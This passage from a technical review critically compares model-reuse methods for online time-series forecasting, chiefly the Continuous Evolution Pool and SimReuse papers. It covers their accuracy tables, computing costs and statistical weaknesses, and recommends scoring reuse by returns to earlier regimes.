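*Continuous Evolution Pool* compares seven networks with and without its pool on eight datasets. The pool lowered the error in 47 of the 56 pairs, left it unchanged in the seven on road traffic, and raised it in two, both on weather data. The average reduction over all 56 pairs was 3.5%. The pool never added a forecaster on the traffic data, so the identical errors there show that the programs with and without it behave alike when it does nothing.

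A third of the total improvement comes from one network, TCN, which was the least accurate of the seven on every dataset except road traffic. The other six networks improved by 2.7% on average. If the operator picked the best network for each dataset both before and after adding the pool, the improvement would be 1.9%.

The paper's component test used TCN. The version without new forecasters had an average error of 0.844, 10.8% higher than the full method's 0.762. But that version is the plain network, so it also lacks the rule for skipping suspicious updates and the temporary change in each new forecaster's learning rate. A version that adds forecasters but apparently has neither of these features scored 0.792. By this comparison, new forecasters account for about 0.05 of the 0.08 difference, and the other two features account for the rest. A single live model could also skip suspicious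 updates or use a different learning rate, but the paper includes no such test.

It is also unclear how much the new forecasters stored earlier regimes for reuse. On the electricity data, the pool lowered TCN's error by 10%, but the reported model size matches that of a single forecaster. The pool may have created copies that helped for a short time and then deleted them. Such copies can speed up adaptation to a new level without preserving an old regime.

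### Replay methods and pretrained forecasters

The table compares the pool with four earlier online methods and three pretrained models. Experience replay (ER) mixes stored examples with new ones during training, and DER++ also trains the model to reproduce its earlier outputs. FSNet combines a slowly learning network with fast adapters and a memory, while OneNet combines the weighted forecasts of two models. All four use TCN here. The pretrained models, Chronos 2, Moirai 2.0 and TimesFM 2.5, are used without training on these series. The figures are squared errors averaged over horizons of 30 and 60 steps.

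| Dataset | TCN alone | TCN with pool | Best of the four online methods | Best network, no pool | Best network with pool | Best pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.344 | 0.309 | 0.425 | 0.275 | 0.256 | 0.355 |
| Transformer 1, hourly | 0.463 | 0.459 | 0.407 | 0.303 | 0.301 | 0.308 |
| Transformer 2, hourly | 3.166 | 2.804 | 3.073 | 2.566 | 2.458 | 2.237 |
| Transformer 1, 15-minute | 0.981 | 0.801 | 1.093 | 0.719 | 0.716 | 0.816 |
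| Transformer 2, 15-minute | 0.271 | 0.264 | 0.285 | 0.232 | 0.227 | 0.350 |
| Exchange rates | 0.542 | 0.412 | 1.130 | 0.295 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
| Road traffic | 0.691 | 0.691 | 0.673 | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.597 |
| Weather | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.414 | 0.341 | 0.340 | 0.373 |

The pool beat all four online methods on six of the eight datasets, but a plain TCN with no memory also beat all four on five. On exchange rates, the four methods' errors were 2.7 to 8.5 times the pool's, but the pool's error was only 24% below the plain TCN's. Beating methods that do worse than a network with no memory is weak evidence that reuse helps. The paper attributes the replay methods' failure to delayed feedback and to their small stores, which soon lose older regimes.

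The comparison with pretrained models has a similar weakness. The best small network beat all three pretrained models on seven of the eight datasets, with or without the pool, and the pool did not change the ranking on any dataset. The small-network column also shows the best of seven candidates, chosen after the test, while the pretrained column shows the best of three.

The short look-back window made the test harder for the pretrained models than a real deployment would be. The window was 60 values in all benchmarks, which is only 15 hours of 15-minute data, so no model could see a full daily cycle in that data. Pretrained forecasters can usually work with much longer histories, and an operator should let them. However, the benchmarks are widely used public datasets, and parts of them may have been in the pretraining data, which would have made the test easier.

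The linear network and its pool take up about 0.33 MB on average, compared with 43 to 882 MB for the pretrained models. The smaller size is an advantage if the forecaster has to run and learn on a small local device.

### The accuracy and cost of SimReuse

SimReuse aims to match the accuracy of periodic retraining with less computation. *An Efficient Model Maintenance Approach for MLOps* reports no significant difference in error between SimReuse and periodic retraining (p = 0.945) or between SimReuse and retraining after detected changes (p = 0.574). Neither result shows that the methods are equally accurate. The test pooled errors from five series without pairing them, and typical errors on the Zurich electricity series are tens of times larger than on the weather series. With so much variation between series, the test could easily miss even a doubling of the error on one of them.

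The individual results vary widely. For the recurrent network and the random forest, the paper gives 40 comparisons of squared error across five series and four ways of choosing a segment. Reuse had a lower error than periodic retraining in 15 of them, the same error in one and a higher error in 24. It had a lower error than retraining after detected changes in 21 of the 40. Compared with periodic retraining, the best result for reuse was a 61% lower error for the random forest on New South Wales electricity prices, and the worst was an error 12 times as high on the weather series.

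The two columns also seem to cover different periods. The paper states that it reports errors only for segments in which SimReuse reused a model. These segments differ between the four ways of choosing, yet the random forest's error with periodic retraining is the same for all four on each series. Some of the differences in error may therefore arise because some periods are easier to forecast.

The average computing costs per year were:

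| Method | Time (seconds) | Cost (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic retraining | 493.4 | 0.0157 |
| Retraining after detected changes | 66.6 | 0.0020 |
| SimReuse | 56.2 | 0.0018 |

SimReuse thus took about one eighth as much time as periodic retraining. But it reduced the number of retrainings by only 36 to 50%, depending on the series, which would cut the time by a factor of 1.6 to 2. The time for periodic retraining also includes a search over segment lengths, which an operator would not need to repeat at every update.

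SimReuse's cost was only about 12% lower than that of retraining after detected changes. It was lower on two of the five series and higher on the other three. This comparison is the more demanding one because detection already avoids many retrainings. In Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues' test on ING's servers, detection halved the number of retrainings compared with a monthly schedule.

For models this small, the savings are trivial. SimReuse saved about 1.4 cents a year compared with periodic retraining, while storing the paper's largest models would cost an estimated 7.7 cents a year at most. Reuse becomes worthwhile when training is expensive. In the paper's example of a model that takes a week to train on a rented server, each avoided retraining saves $822.

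### Scoring by returns

Earlier regimes rarely return, so an average over a whole test hides most of the effect of reuse. In the hypothetical 36-month record, with nine months of training and 27 of forecasting, suppose noon demand is 50 GW, the noise has a variance of 1 GW², and the live model removes 60% of its remaining bias after each month. Its average squared error over the 27 months is then 6.0 GW². Loading perfect checkpoints one month after each return lowers this by about 4%, to 5.8 GW². But in the first month that each checkpoint is in use, the average squared error falls by 67%, from 3.0 to 1.0 GW².

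A slightly better learning rate could easily change the overall average by more than 4%. The operator should therefore report errors by position within each return:

- **The batch in which the regime returns.** A system that waits for a complete batch cannot gain anything here. One that chooses from the input window or predicts the return can.
- **The first batch after that.** The benefit of a checkpoint should be largest here, because the live model has had the least time to adapt.
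- **Later batches.** These show how quickly the live model catches up, and so how long the benefit lasts.
- **Batches in new or unchanged regimes.** Any checkpoint loaded here is a mistake, and the extra error counts against the system.

The sample size is the number of times an earlier regime returns, not the number of batches. The example has three usable returns. Even if reuse does better on all three, the probability of that by chance is 1/8. For five out of five, it would be 1/32, or about 3%. Running more random seeds, networks or horizons on the same three returns makes each measurement more precise but does not increase the sample size.

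Fentazi and colleagues estimate margins of error by repeatedly resampling blocks of two seasonal cycles, such as two days of hourly data, to account for the dependence between neighbouring errors. To judge reuse, the operator should resample whole returns of a regime, because all batches within one return depend on the same checkpoint and conditions.

*Continuous Evolution Pool* comes closest to this kind of scoring, with a plot of errors as an earlier regime returns in a 15-minute transformer series. The error of the single-model baseline rises sharply while the pool's stays low. Successful reuse should produce this pattern, but the plot shows only one return, and the baseline takes just one gradient step per forecast.

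An operator whose series contains too few returns to an earlier regime can combine several series, for example from different substations. If a factory near each substation closes and reopens at a different time, each reopening adds evidence. A national lockdown affects all the substations at once, so it counts as little more than one event.
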